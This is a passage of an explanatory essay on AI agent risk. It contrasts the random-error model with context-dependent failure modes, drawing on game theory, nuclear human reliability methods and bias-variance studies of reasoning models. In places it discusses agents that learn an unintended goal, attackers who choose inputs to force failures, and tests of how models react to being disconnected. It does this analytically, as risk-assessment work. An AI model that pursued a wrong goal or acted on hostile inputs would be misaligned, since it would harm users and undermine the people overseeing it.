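# Modelling AI agent errors as structured failure modes rather than random noise

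## What it means to treat an agent's errors as random

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions, usually with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment software. Anyone who wants to estimate the harm an agent's mistakes could do has to make an assumption about their pattern. The simplest assumption is that they have no pattern and occur at a steady rate, much as a typist occasionally hits a wrong key. A single number, the error rate, then represents everything that can go wrong. The alternative is to identify the conditions under which particular mistakes recur, and to estimate how often those conditions arise and what happens when they do.

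A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The context of a run is the instructions, inputs, tools and circumstances in which the agent acts. An error is an action, or a failure to act, that departs from what the people who set the task intended or would have accepted, whether or not it causes harm. Severity is the harm that results if an error occurs, which is separate from how often it occurs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a "risk matrix" from aviation that rates probability and severity on separate five-step scales. The more severe the outcome, the lower the probability that regulators accept.

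A failure mode is an error that recurs under identifiable conditions. If an agent that files invoices misreads a total once in a few thousand documents, and nobody can find a reason, the error is random for practical purposes. But if the agent swaps day and month whenever a supplier writes the day first, that is a failure mode, and the agent will do it again on the next such invoice. The two errors may be equally frequent over a year if few suppliers write dates that way.

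### The random-error model

In the random-error model every action fails independently, with the same probability and in no particular direction. Write p for the probability that an action fails. The action succeeds with probability 1 − p. Because the actions are independent, their probabilities multiply: two actions both succeed with probability (1 − p)(1 − p), and all n actions of a run succeed with probability

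(1 − p)^n.

Either every action succeeds or at least one fails, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, a run of 10 actions has about a 90% chance of finishing without error, a run of 100 has about a 37% chance, and a run of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The average number of failures is n times p. Unlike the two formulas, this average holds whether or not the failures are independent, so a correct average rate gives a correct average count even where the rest of the model is wrong.

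In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) uses (1 − p)^n as the basis for a proposed half-life for agents on tasks where every subtask has to succeed. Clymer and colleagues write the risk from n AI subsystems as 1 − (1 − p)^n, but reject this formula as naive.

Nobody can quarrel with the algebra. The description of the agent is another matter, and it comes to five assumptions:

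1. The rate is the same in every context. An average of 1% can also come from an agent that errs in 10% of its actions in a tenth of contexts and never errs elsewhere. A customer whose work lies wholly in that tenth will see a clean run of 100 actions about once in 38,000 attempts. The formula, fed with the average rate, gives better than one in three.

2. Steps are independent. A failure at one action makes a failure at the next neither more nor less likely. An agent that misreads its instructions at the outset and builds on the misreading breaks this assumption.

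3. Copies are independent. A company may run thousands of agents on one underlying AI model, and the assumption is that an error by one of them is no evidence about the others. Engineers speak of common-cause failure when several components fail at once because they share a cause.

4. Errors have no preferred direction. If a bookkeeping agent gets 10,000 entries wrong by a dollar each, up or down at random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically out by about $100. If every error favours the same side, the total is out by $10,000.

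5. Nobody chooses the inputs. A lock with a four-digit code opens to one code in 10,000. That is its failure rate against a passer-by who tries a code at random, and it is no guide at all to what happens when somebody has found the code.

The formula for the chance of an error-free run assumes only that the error rate is constant and that steps are independent. Applying it to a whole fleet also assumes that copies of the agent fail independently. The direction of errors and the choice of inputs do not appear in the formula, so assumptions about them are easy to overlook. Using the p measured in testing as the p for deployment relies on an assumption about inputs, and multiplying the number of failures by their average severity relies on one about direction.

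### Trembling hands

Much of the model's appeal is its convenience, since a single rate is easy to measure and multiply. Similar assumptions also have a long history in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and game theorists have examined them closely.

The central concept of game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Such an equilibrium can rest on a threat that is never carried out. *The ideas of Reinhard Selten* (Moldovanu and Ockenfels, 2016) gives the example of a firm that stays out of a market because the incumbent would respond to its entry with a ruinous price war. The war would hurt the incumbent too, but as long as the newcomer stays out, the incumbent never has to fight it, so the pair of strategies counts as an equilibrium. In *Reexamination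 of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), the economist Reinhard Selten addressed this problem by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes, as if their hands trembled. If the newcomer sometimes enters by accident, an incumbent committed to fighting sometimes has to fight a war that hurts it. An equilibrium is "perfect" in Selten's sense if it is the limit of equilibria of games with such mistakes as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

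The mechanics, as van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets them out, are simple. A player who intends to choose action c with probability s(c) in fact chooses it with probability

(1 − ε)·s(c) + ε·σ(c),

where ε is the chance of what Selten called "momentary insanity" and σ(c) is the chance that the insanity ends in action c. Mistakes are independent from one decision point to the next and from one player to another, and ε does not depend on what the player intended. Selten left σ open, so that these trembles may lean towards some mistakes. The even version, in which all mistakes are equally likely, comes from later work by John Harsanyi and Selten in 1988. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) uses a uniform tremble too, with the same minimum probability for every action at every decision point, as the simplest form available. With three actions,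 ε at 3% and an equal σ for each, the intended action comes out 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. Here are most of the ingredients of the random-error model: one rate, independent steps, independent players, no direction.

Evenness matters a great deal, as a small game shows. The game is adapted from one of van Damme's, with a number filled in. Two players choose at the same time, and each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

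| First player's choice | Second player chooses Left | Second player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Good | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bad | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

Suppose the first player intends to play Out. The second player's choice then matters only if the first player slips. Suppose slips to Good and to Bad each have probability ξ. The second player's expected payoff from these slips is 2ξ with Left and 3ξ with Right, so the second player prepares for Bad by choosing Right. The first player would get only 1 by playing Good against Right, so Out remains the better choice, and both players end up with 2.

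Roger Myerson thought it unreasonable to expect Bad as often as Good. Bad is worse for the first player whatever the second player does, so the first player should try harder to avoid it. *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) introduced proper equilibrium, which requires that if one mistake leaves a player with a lower payoff than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's, with ε shrinking to zero. In the example, the second player now gets at least ξ from the first player's slips by playing Left, and at most 3εξ by playing Right, so Left is better once ε falls below a third. The first player expects Left and therefore switches from Out to Good, earning 3. Mistakes become vanishingly rare in both versions, but the outcome of the game still depends on which mistake is more likely.

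Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, use effort to explain why more harmful mistakes should be rarer. Players in their model can make mistakes less likely through effort, but eliminating them altogether is prohibitively hard. Each player reduces the chance of a mistake until reducing it further would take more effort than the avoided loss justifies. In one of their examples, the chance of a mistake is δ/(δ + l), where l is the loss from the mistake and δ is the weight of the effort. If δ is 0.01, a mistake with a loss of 1 happens about 1% of the time, and a mistake with a loss of 100 happens about 0.01% of the time. The expected loss is about 0.01 in both cases, and it can never exceed δ, however serious the mistake. Structure in errors can therefore lower risk as well as raise it. Someone who applied the 1% rate to the larger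 mistake would put its expected loss at 1, a hundred times too high.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, arrive at a similar pattern from statistics. Their players choose among actions according to relative expected payoff, with some error, and expect others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, all these expectations are consistent with one another. In the common "logit" version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. With λ at 1, a player picks the worse of two actions 27% of the time if its expected payoff is 1 lower, and 0.7% of the time if it is 5 lower. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments. Trembles have no such empirical basis. Moldovanu and Ockenfels recount that Selten kept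 the theory of perfect rationality strictly apart from the study of how people behave. Trembles belong to the theory, where they are used to rule out equilibria, so they are not evidence that people or machines err evenly.

The comforting results also depend on mistakes being rare when they hurt the player who makes them. Nothing in those results keeps a mistake rare if it harms only someone else. For an AI agent, then, the results are comforting only to the extent that its training has made it avoid the errors that people find severe.

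Game theorists have also tested the assumption of a constant error rate. In certain models of populations whose members keep adjusting their strategies, a small amount of random mutation selects one equilibrium in the long run. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that this result requires mutation rates that do not vary too much between states of the population. If the rates can vary freely, any state that would be stationary without mutation can be selected. Van Damme and Weibull reply that when mistakes come from limited effort, the rates stay close enough, under mild conditions, to preserve the original result. A constant rate may therefore be a harmless simplification even where it is false, but this has to be shown.

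The assumption that errors at different steps are independent has drawn stronger criticism. If trembles are independent, a player who has watched an opponent blunder on five moves must still expect near-perfect play on the sixth. Van Damme lists many critics of this idea, including Ken Binmore, who holds that human rationality may differ from the ideal in systematic ways and urges theorists to model the thinking behind the differences.

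An unexpected move may also be deliberate. In another of van Damme's examples, a player can take a sure payoff of 2 or go on to a second game, which has one equilibrium that pays the player 3 and another that pays 1. If the player goes on, the better reading is that they are after the 3, because nobody would sensibly give up 2 in the hope of 1. An opponent who treats the move as a random error, or trembling hand, could expect the equilibrium that pays 1 and so predict the player's next move wrongly.

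### One average, two fleets

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each takes 100 actions a day. On average, one in 10,000 of these 100,000 daily actions is harmful. If the errors are random, the agents take about 10 harmful actions every day, give or take about 3. A day with 30 or more would come about once in four million days, and a day with none about once in 22,000.

Now suppose the same fleet makes no errors on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, a condition arises that all the agents mishandle, and 10% of their actions, or 10,000, are harmful. The average over the 1,000 days is still 10 harmful actions a day, or one in every 10,000 actions.

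A tester who watches the random fleet for 30 days will count about 300 harmful actions and estimate the rate accurately. A tester who watches the other fleet will see no harmful actions in about 97 months out of 100, and in most of the remaining months a single bad day will make the rate look some 33 times too high. For this second fleet, the formula for at least one failure gives a near-certain chance of harm on any given day, when the true chance is one in 1,000, and it doesn't show how much harm a bad day would bring.

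Even when the average is the same, it can matter how many harmful actions happen at once. The two fleets do the same total harm in the long run if every harmful action does equal damage and the damages add up, but often damages don't simply add up. If the company's staff can catch and reverse 50 harmful actions a day, they will undo nearly all of the random fleet's errors, but on the other fleet's bad day they will be left with 9,950 actions that they cannot undo. However, somebody may discover a condition that recurs. If the company learns to recognise the bad day in advance, it can switch the agents off and avoid the harm entirely, which it cannot do with random slips.

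Real agents may not resemble either fleet, and only measurement can show how much structure their errors have. To estimate risk, we need to know whether the random-error model understates the danger when mistakes recur under particular conditions, when many copies share them, when they serve a wrong goal or when hostile inputs trigger them. We also need to know when the simple model is good enough or even too pessimistic.

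## How human reliability analysis moved from random error to context

Decades before AI agents existed, nuclear engineers had to choose between modelling human error as a rate or as a list of failure modes. Human reliability analysis is the part of a plant's risk assessment that estimates how likely staff are to make errors that affect safety. In the 1970s and early 1980s, analysts relied mainly on error rates for single tasks. By the mid-1990s, a group working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concluded that serious accidents seldom result from random errors on single tasks. The group proposed instead to estimate how often a plant enters a state in which trained staff are likely to make mistakes.

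### Where operators enter the calculation

A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor starts from an initiating event, such as a leak in the cooling system. The analyst draws an event tree, in which each fork is the success or failure of something the plant then needs. Fault trees show which broken pumps, closed valves or missing signals would cause each failure. To find how often a path through the event tree occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along the path. If a leak occurs once in 50 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 10,000, that path occurs about twice in a million years.

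These trees include people's errors as human failure events, each of which is the loss of a function, system or component because of something the staff did or failed to do. The same tree can contain both "pump fails to start" and "operator fails to start pump". In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) describe the aim as treating human actions as components in the operation of the system. Human reliability analysis has to supply a probability for each of these components.

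### THERP: error rates with corrections

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is one of the most widely used methods of human reliability analysis. It grew out of work on the assembly of nuclear weapons. Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann described how to apply it to reactors in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). Bell and Swain's procedure is the companion to that handbook.

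The analyst visits the plant and has operators talk through the task until the analyst could perform it, or at least follow it fully. The analyst then breaks the task into steps, lists the possible errors at each step and draws them as a tree, with a success branch and a failure branch for every step. Next, the analyst looks up a nominal probability for each error. For example, the probability is 0.01 for skipping an item in a long written procedure without boxes to tick, 0.006 for misreading a number on a chart recorder and 0.001 for misreading one on a digital display.

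Each figure is the middle of a range. An "error factor" of 3 means that the range runs from a third of the figure to three times the figure and should contain about 90% of cases. Bell and Swain acknowledge that these ranges rest on judgement, and that most of the rates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Unless otherwise noted in the tables, the rates apply to normal operation, without unusual stress, by staff with at least six months in the job.

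One of their examples concerns work outside the control room after an accident has begun. The control room may forget to order the work, and the operator sent to do it may omit any of three jobs on valves and pump rooms. Each of these four omissions has a nominal probability of 0.01, so the chance that none occurs is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, which leaves a 3.9% chance of failure. This is the random-error model with p = 1% and n = 4.

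In THERP, the analyst then adjusts these initial rates for performance shaping factors, which are features of the workplace, the task or the person that make errors more or less likely. If a plant labels its valves badly, for example, the analyst moves the rate towards the top of its range. If bad labels raised the rate for each of the three outdoor omissions to 0.03, the chance of failure would rise from 3.9% to 9.6%.

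The analyst also has to consider dependence, meaning that failure at one step changes the chance of failure at the next. THERP has five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the probability that the second action fails if the two actions are independent, and each formula gives the probability that the second fails when the first has failed.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second action fails too | Value if k = 0.01 |
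|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position with probability 0.01, and a colleague checking independently misses the mistake with the same probability. The chance of an undetected error is then one in 10,000. But if the colleague trusts the operator and barely looks, the analyst may judge dependence to be high and raise the colleague's probability of missing the mistake to 0.505. The chance of an undetected error is then about one in 200, so the check roughly halves the risk instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

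In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) note that the weights in these formulas move the failure probability 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100% of the way from independence to certain failure. The handbook gave no documented grounds for these percentages and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have applied them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated the percentages for pairs of actions by student operators starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates for the eight pairs they list range from 20% to 100%. This suggests that dependence can be strong and varies a lot, but each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

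THERP's error rates vary with conditions and its steps can depend on one another, so it was never a model of pure randomness. Its main limitation was the kind of error it covered. An analyst who builds a tree from a procedure's steps will find ways someone can skip or bungle a step, but Bell and Swain say that analysts only occasionally consider actions outside the procedure. They recognise that misdiagnosing the state of the plant can have a considerable impact, but they had little data on such errors. For an abnormal event, they recommend a model in which the chance of a wrong diagnosis depends on the time since the first compelling sign of trouble.

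### Three Mile Island

*A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)* (Cooper, Ramey-Smith et al., 1996) reports that a commission reviewing the first comprehensive reactor risk study listed five weaknesses in the study's treatment of people. One was that it ignored the possibility that operators might make an accident worse, which happened six months after the review.

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked the flow, and a maintenance tag hid the indicator that showed the valves were closed. As pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape for more than two hours. The control panel showed the relief valve as closed because the indicator light tracked the electrical signal to the valve rather than its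 position.

Meanwhile, emergency pumps were forcing water into the system. The operators' training had stressed the danger of letting the system go "solid", or completely full of water, with no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. Their instruments suggested this was about to happen, so they cut the flow. The core overheated and suffered serious damage. There were other signs that the valve was open, but the operators twice misread the temperature in its drain pipe and blamed high core temperatures on faulty instruments. The computer printout of plant readings was running more than two hours late. A new shift finally worked out that the valve was open.

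Cutting the flow was a sensible precaution to operators with that panel and that training, though it seems baffling to anyone who knows the true state of the plant. The tables of nominal error rates have no entry for this decision because the operators acted intentionally, rather than skipping a step or grabbing the wrong switch by accident.

Human reliability analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which someone fails to take a required action, from errors of commission, in which someone takes an action that makes matters worse, such as shutting off a pump the plant needs. Risk assessments modelled omissions almost exclusively, partly because procedures list the actions people can omit, whereas the wrong actions they could take are practically unlimited.

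After the accident, American plants rewrote procedures, changed training and installed new equipment. Yet in 1995 an NRC office identified 14 events in the preceding 41 months, about four a year, in which staff had inappropriately bypassed or disabled safety systems. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier case, at Crystal River in December 1991, in which a spray valve stuck open while the panel showed it closed. As the pressure fell, the operators violated their procedures by blocking the automatic emergency injection of water for six minutes. Supervisors then had them unblock it, and the core was unharmed.

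In another set of 11 events in which human actions played a large part, unusual plant conditions and gaps in the procedures for them strongly influenced eight. Six of the 11 involved errors of commission. These counts show that such errors recurred, but not how likely an operator was to make one, because investigators wrote up the occasions when things went wrong and nobody counted the times crews recognized that a panel was misleading.

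### ATHEANA and the sum over contexts

Cooper and colleagues designed ATHEANA to bring such errors into risk assessments. Their central term is the error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes a particular error likely. At Three Mile Island, this context included the stuck valve, the misleading light and the training about solid systems. An unsafe action is something a person then does, or fails to do, that reduces safety. The risk analyst puts its effect on the plant into the tree as a human failure event.

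Different unsafe actions can produce the same human failure event. An operator who fails to open a valve may have skipped the line in the procedure, misread the valve's number, followed the wrong procedure after misunderstanding the situation, or deliberately changed the order of the steps because another order seemed better. Risk assessments traditionally record all four as "operator fails to open valve", even though these actions have different causes and need different remedies.

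Cooper and colleagues call the link between context and action an error mechanism. Most mechanisms are useful habits of mind. Operators usually diagnose a fault by matching it to a familiar pattern, because analysing every alarm from first principles would take too long. The habit fails when an unfamiliar fault resembles a familiar one. Training staff reported that they could make crews fail in a simulator by choosing the right combination of plant conditions and expectations, which would be hard to explain if errors were random.

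The same reasoning affects what counts as a repair. Cooper and colleagues borrow a distinction between the "tokens" of an incident, the particular factors present that day, and the "types" to which they belong. If a faulty procedure contributed to an incident, correcting it removes a token. Finding out why the plant's review of procedures let the fault through may help remove similar faults before they cause trouble.

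To calculate the probability of a human failure event E in an accident scenario S, the analyst adds up the ways it can happen:

P(E | S) = Σ P(context | S) × P(unsafe action | context, S).

The sum runs over every relevant combination of unsafe action and context. The vertical bar means "given", so the first factor is how often the context arises in that scenario, and the second is how often people err in that context. The sum counts only errors that the staff fail to correct in time.

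Suppose an accident unfolds as expected 99% of the time, and operators then err once in 1,000 cases. In the other 1%, the instruments give misleading readings and operators err half the time. The overall probability of error is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, and more than four fifths of it comes from the rare context. An analyst who studied only the expected course of the accident would report 0.1%. Better labels or more practice at routine steps would barely reduce the true figure.

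### The trial on a small leak

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on an existing risk assessment of Unit 1 at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia. They chose an accident with a small coolant leak, in which pumps must inject water at high pressure. For this accident, the assessment's model included only errors of omission. The team asked what might lead operators to switch the pumps off while the plant still needed them, and leave them off until the core was damaged.

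The team began with the plant's emergency procedure, which tells operators to stop the pumps once four conditions hold. The coolant must be far enough below its boiling point, the steam generators must be able to remove heat, the pressure must be stable and increasing, and the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure, must show enough water. The team then looked for ways these conditions could appear to hold while the leak continued. If two of the four pressure instruments stick at a high reading, both the pressure and the margin below boiling look satisfactory. If the leak is a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer's water level reading is wrong, as it was at Three Mile Island.

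The team assumed that half of small leaks come from a stuck relief valve. It put the chance that two pressure instruments would be stuck high at 0.01. The operators would also have to miss the mounting evidence that something was wrong. As a stand-in for poor mental clarity, the team used the chance that the accident happens between 2 and 6 in the morning, which it put at 0.15. The probability of the human failure event was therefore

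0.5 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.00075, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Multiplying this by about 0.02 small leaks a year gave a core damage frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in about 67,000 years of operation.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are rough. All three factors in the formula describe the context, and none covers the chance that operators switch off the pumps once that context has arisen, so the calculation in effect treats the error as certain. If only one crew in ten would make the error, the result falls to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. But the trial covered only one context for one unsafe action, and any others would add to the total. The trial did show that an error missing from the model altogether could plausibly make a visible difference to the estimated risk. It also gave the plant two specific things to work on, the pressure instruments and the wording of the four conditions.

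### Grading the context as a whole

Searching for particular contexts takes a lot of work. Erik Hollnagel's *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (1998), known as CREAM, describes a method that takes less. The analyst rates nine common performance conditions, including the available time, the quality of procedures, the time of day and the number of goals people must pursue at once. The number of conditions that help and the number that hinder then determine which of four control modes applies. These modes describe how much control people have over what they are doing.

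| Control mode | How people choose the next action | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Looking ahead to wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | Following a known plan or procedure | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | Reacting to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Almost without thought, as in panic | 0.1 to 1 |

Behaviour resembles random error only in the scrambled mode, where the error rate is highest. In Hollnagel's scheme, the error rate depends almost entirely on context, and no task has a rate of its own before the analyst considers the circumstances. But the rates are imprecise, since the strategic range alone spans a factor of 2,000 and a rate of 0.005 could belong to either of the first two modes. The scheme also gives little indication of which error to expect, so it would not have led anyone to the pressure instruments at Surry.

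### What reviewers and simulator crews found

In a December 1999 letter, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, reviewed a revised version of ATHEANA. The committee called the shift from "human error" to context an appropriate change of paradigm. It judged the qualitative part of the method well advanced but thought the quantitative part still needed significant development. It accepted that analysts can estimate how often plant conditions arise, but thought the probabilities of performance shaping factors were much harder to evaluate. The developers had taken figures for part of the calculation from an older method without adapting them.

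The committee also objected to the central term, "error-forcing context." The document defined it as a situation in which error is likely, yet elsewhere allowed for contexts too weak to raise the chance of error. If any context can count as error-forcing, no one can test the claim that such contexts cause the serious errors.

The committee also feared that the search would discourage people from trying the method, because it required a team that included plant operators, risk analysts and specialists in human reliability. A worked example about a fire did not convince the committee that the method gave better results than simpler ones. The committee asked for a screening process to decide which actions warranted the full analysis. It saw no need to replace the THERP handbook's methods for errors in routine maintenance and testing, which it considered satisfactory.

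The NRC published the revised version as *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000), changing "Error" in the original name to "Event". The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) introduced a simpler procedure. It weakens the definition of an error-forcing context to one in which unsafe actions are more likely. Analysts using it assess the ordinary course of an accident as well as deviations from it. Experts now estimate the probabilities in a structured discussion, where they describe the evidence, give individual estimates and then agree on a common one. This addresses the complaint about borrowed figures, but it makes the result depend heavily on which experts take part.

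Experiments with real crews gave the contextual view its best support. In the late 2000s, the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study compared the predictions of more than a dozen methods with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. In one simulated accident, a tube burst inside a steam generator. One crew failed to isolate the damaged generator within the time allowed when the usual signs were present, but seven failed when a broken steam line hid the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube.

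Later in the harder version, a relief valve kept leaking after the crews had ordered it shut. Seven crews saw a panel that showed the relief valve as closed, and none of them closed the backup valve within five minutes. All seven crews whose panel showed the relief valve as open did so. This is close to a controlled test of what happened at Three Mile Island. The average failure rate of 50% would have been a poor prediction for either group.

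The methods themselves did less well. Their estimates for the same event often differed by more than a factor of ten, and no method was best throughout. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams applied each method to accidents run on an American plant's simulator, and teams using the same method also reached different answers. Much of the disagreement arose before any calculation, because the analysts disagreed about what the crews would see and find difficult. Only four crews took part in the American study, so it was a better test of the analysts' consistency than of the accuracy of small probabilities.

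The NRC had meanwhile asked its staff to propose models and guidance for the agency's own use. The result was the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) describe in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. IDHEAS divides a task into five functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. Analysts estimate the chance that each relevant function fails and, separately, the chance that time runs out.

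IDHEAS rests more on data than ATHEANA did. NRC staff reviewed the literature on human performance extensively and documented the error data they found. In the version for assessing particular events, a base rate reflects how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Other adverse influences then raise it:

P = base rate × (1 + Σ(w − 1)),

where w is the factor by which one influence would multiply the error rate on its own. If the base rate is 0.001 and two influences have factors of 3 and 5, the result is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4), or 0.007. Multiplying the factors would give 0.015. Whether influences add or multiply makes little difference when there is one of them and a great deal when there are several, and the worst contexts have several. The NRC has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the form of this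 adjustment.

### From operators to agents

No published study appears to apply THERP, ATHEANA, CREAM or IDHEAS to the errors of AI agents. When researchers in this field use language models, it is mostly to study human operators. Applying these methods to AI agents therefore relies on analogy, which is stronger for the methods' structure than for their numbers.

The sum over contexts is a rule of probability and needs no assumption about human psychology, so it holds for anything whose error rate depends on its circumstances. An AI agent can also be misled by its tools as the operators were by their panel. Suppose an agent updates a customer database through a tool that returns "success" when it has received the request, whether or not the change goes through. The agent will carry on as though the record were correct, for much the same reason that the operators left the relief valve open.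 Testing the agent on a tool that works properly would not reveal this problem. Agents can also make errors of commission, and a test that checks whether an agent completed each required step can miss a file it deleted along the way. Where one agent checks another's work, multiplying their error rates can give the wrong probability that both fail, as in the calculation for the two operators.

The tables of human error rates are harder to apply to AI agents. They describe people with ordinary memory and attention who get tired. An agent does not get tired, but it may fail on an input that no operator would find difficult. The tables also rely on people changing slowly. Analysts have used THERP's figures for over 40 years, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and error rates measured on the old model may no longer apply.

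Analysts can test an agent in the same context thousands of times, whereas simulator time with licensed crews is scarce. If seven crews show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 independent agent runs without a failure, that upper limit would be about 0.1%. Repetition could therefore replace much of the expert judgement that the reactor committee found troublesome. But it measures only the second factor in the sum, and only for contexts that someone has thought to construct. It doesn't measure how often those contexts arise in use, which depends on the environment in which the agent works.

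Copying makes the analyst's position worse, because a thousand copies of one agent may not vary as people do. People differ in experience and habits, so a context that makes one crew fail may not make the next one fail. At Halden, seven of the 14 crews still isolated the generator in time when the burst tube was hard to recognise.

The largest gap in the nuclear methods, when applied to AI agents, is that they leave out hostile people. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage and assume that all staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests. ATHEANA keeps the assumption that operators behave rationally. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The methods also assume that contexts arise by accident. In the Surry trial, the stuck valve, the faulty instruments and the early hour coincide in about one small leak in 1,300. But an attacker who can show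 an agent a chosen text sets the probability of the context to 1, so the probability of failure is the probability that the agent errs in that context.

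## Whether an agent repeats the same mistake: bias and variance

An AI agent's runs differ even when it starts the same task afresh under the same conditions, because its language model usually picks each word partly at random. Comparing the runs shows whether the agent makes the same mistake every time, which an average error rate does not. Trying again won't help if it does, but if the mistakes change from run to run, a second attempt may succeed, and a vote among several attempts may do better still.

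### Splitting the error in two

Suppose two agents repeatedly answer the same ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and both are right 70% of the time. The first always gets the same seven questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. The second has a 70% chance of getting any question right and otherwise picks a wrong option at random.

Statisticians tell such agents apart by dividing error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. One way to do this is to write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and to write the correct answer in the same way. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. This measure is called the Brier score. Averaging the lists over many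 runs gives the agent's average answer to a question, and then

average error = bias² + variance.

Here bias² is the squared distance between the correct answer and the average answer, and variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. The varying agent's average answer is 0.7 for the right option and 0.1 for each wrong one, so its bias² is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.12.

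| | Repeats its mistakes | Varies its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Bias² | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Total error | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Error-incoherence, in the last row, is the variance divided by the total error.

The measure is easier to interpret for software tests, which an agent's code either passes or fails. If the agent passes a test in a fraction q of its runs, its bias² on that test is (1 − q)², its variance is q(1 − q) and its total error is 1 − q. Over a large set of tests, error-incoherence equals the chance that a test the agent failed in one run will pass in a new run. That chance is 99% under the random-error model with a failure rate of 1%, and zero for an agent that always fails the same tests.

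### The Hot Mess experiments

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being "a hot mess" and taking actions that serve no goal. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were then the leading reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer).

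The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA and exam questions in many subjects from MMLU. As agents, they tried to fix 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, which checks each repair with unit tests. They also answered safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 samples for every question or task because its average estimates settled at about that number, though estimates for single questions can need more.

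For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples consisted of three answers for each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question. If one of those sets always led a model to the same wrong answer and the other nine never did, 90% of the error by the Brier score would be variance, yet anyone using the bad set would see the same mistake every time. High error-incoherence therefore shows that errors vary over the conditions the tester tried, but not that they are random in the sense of the random-error model.

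In every task and for every model, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two groups. Longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were much more varied. Raising the setting that controls how much a model can reason slightly reduced error-incoherence, except for Sonnet 4.

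Larger Qwen3 models made less varied errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but more varied errors on the questions that took the longest reasoning. On the hardest questions, the Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern but the Llama 3 models did not. The paper also drew on an earlier survey of 15 people, in which some listed 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models, and others ranked the list by either intelligence or coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

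The remaining evidence on size came from a synthetic task. An optimizer is a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer on the bowl-shaped function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

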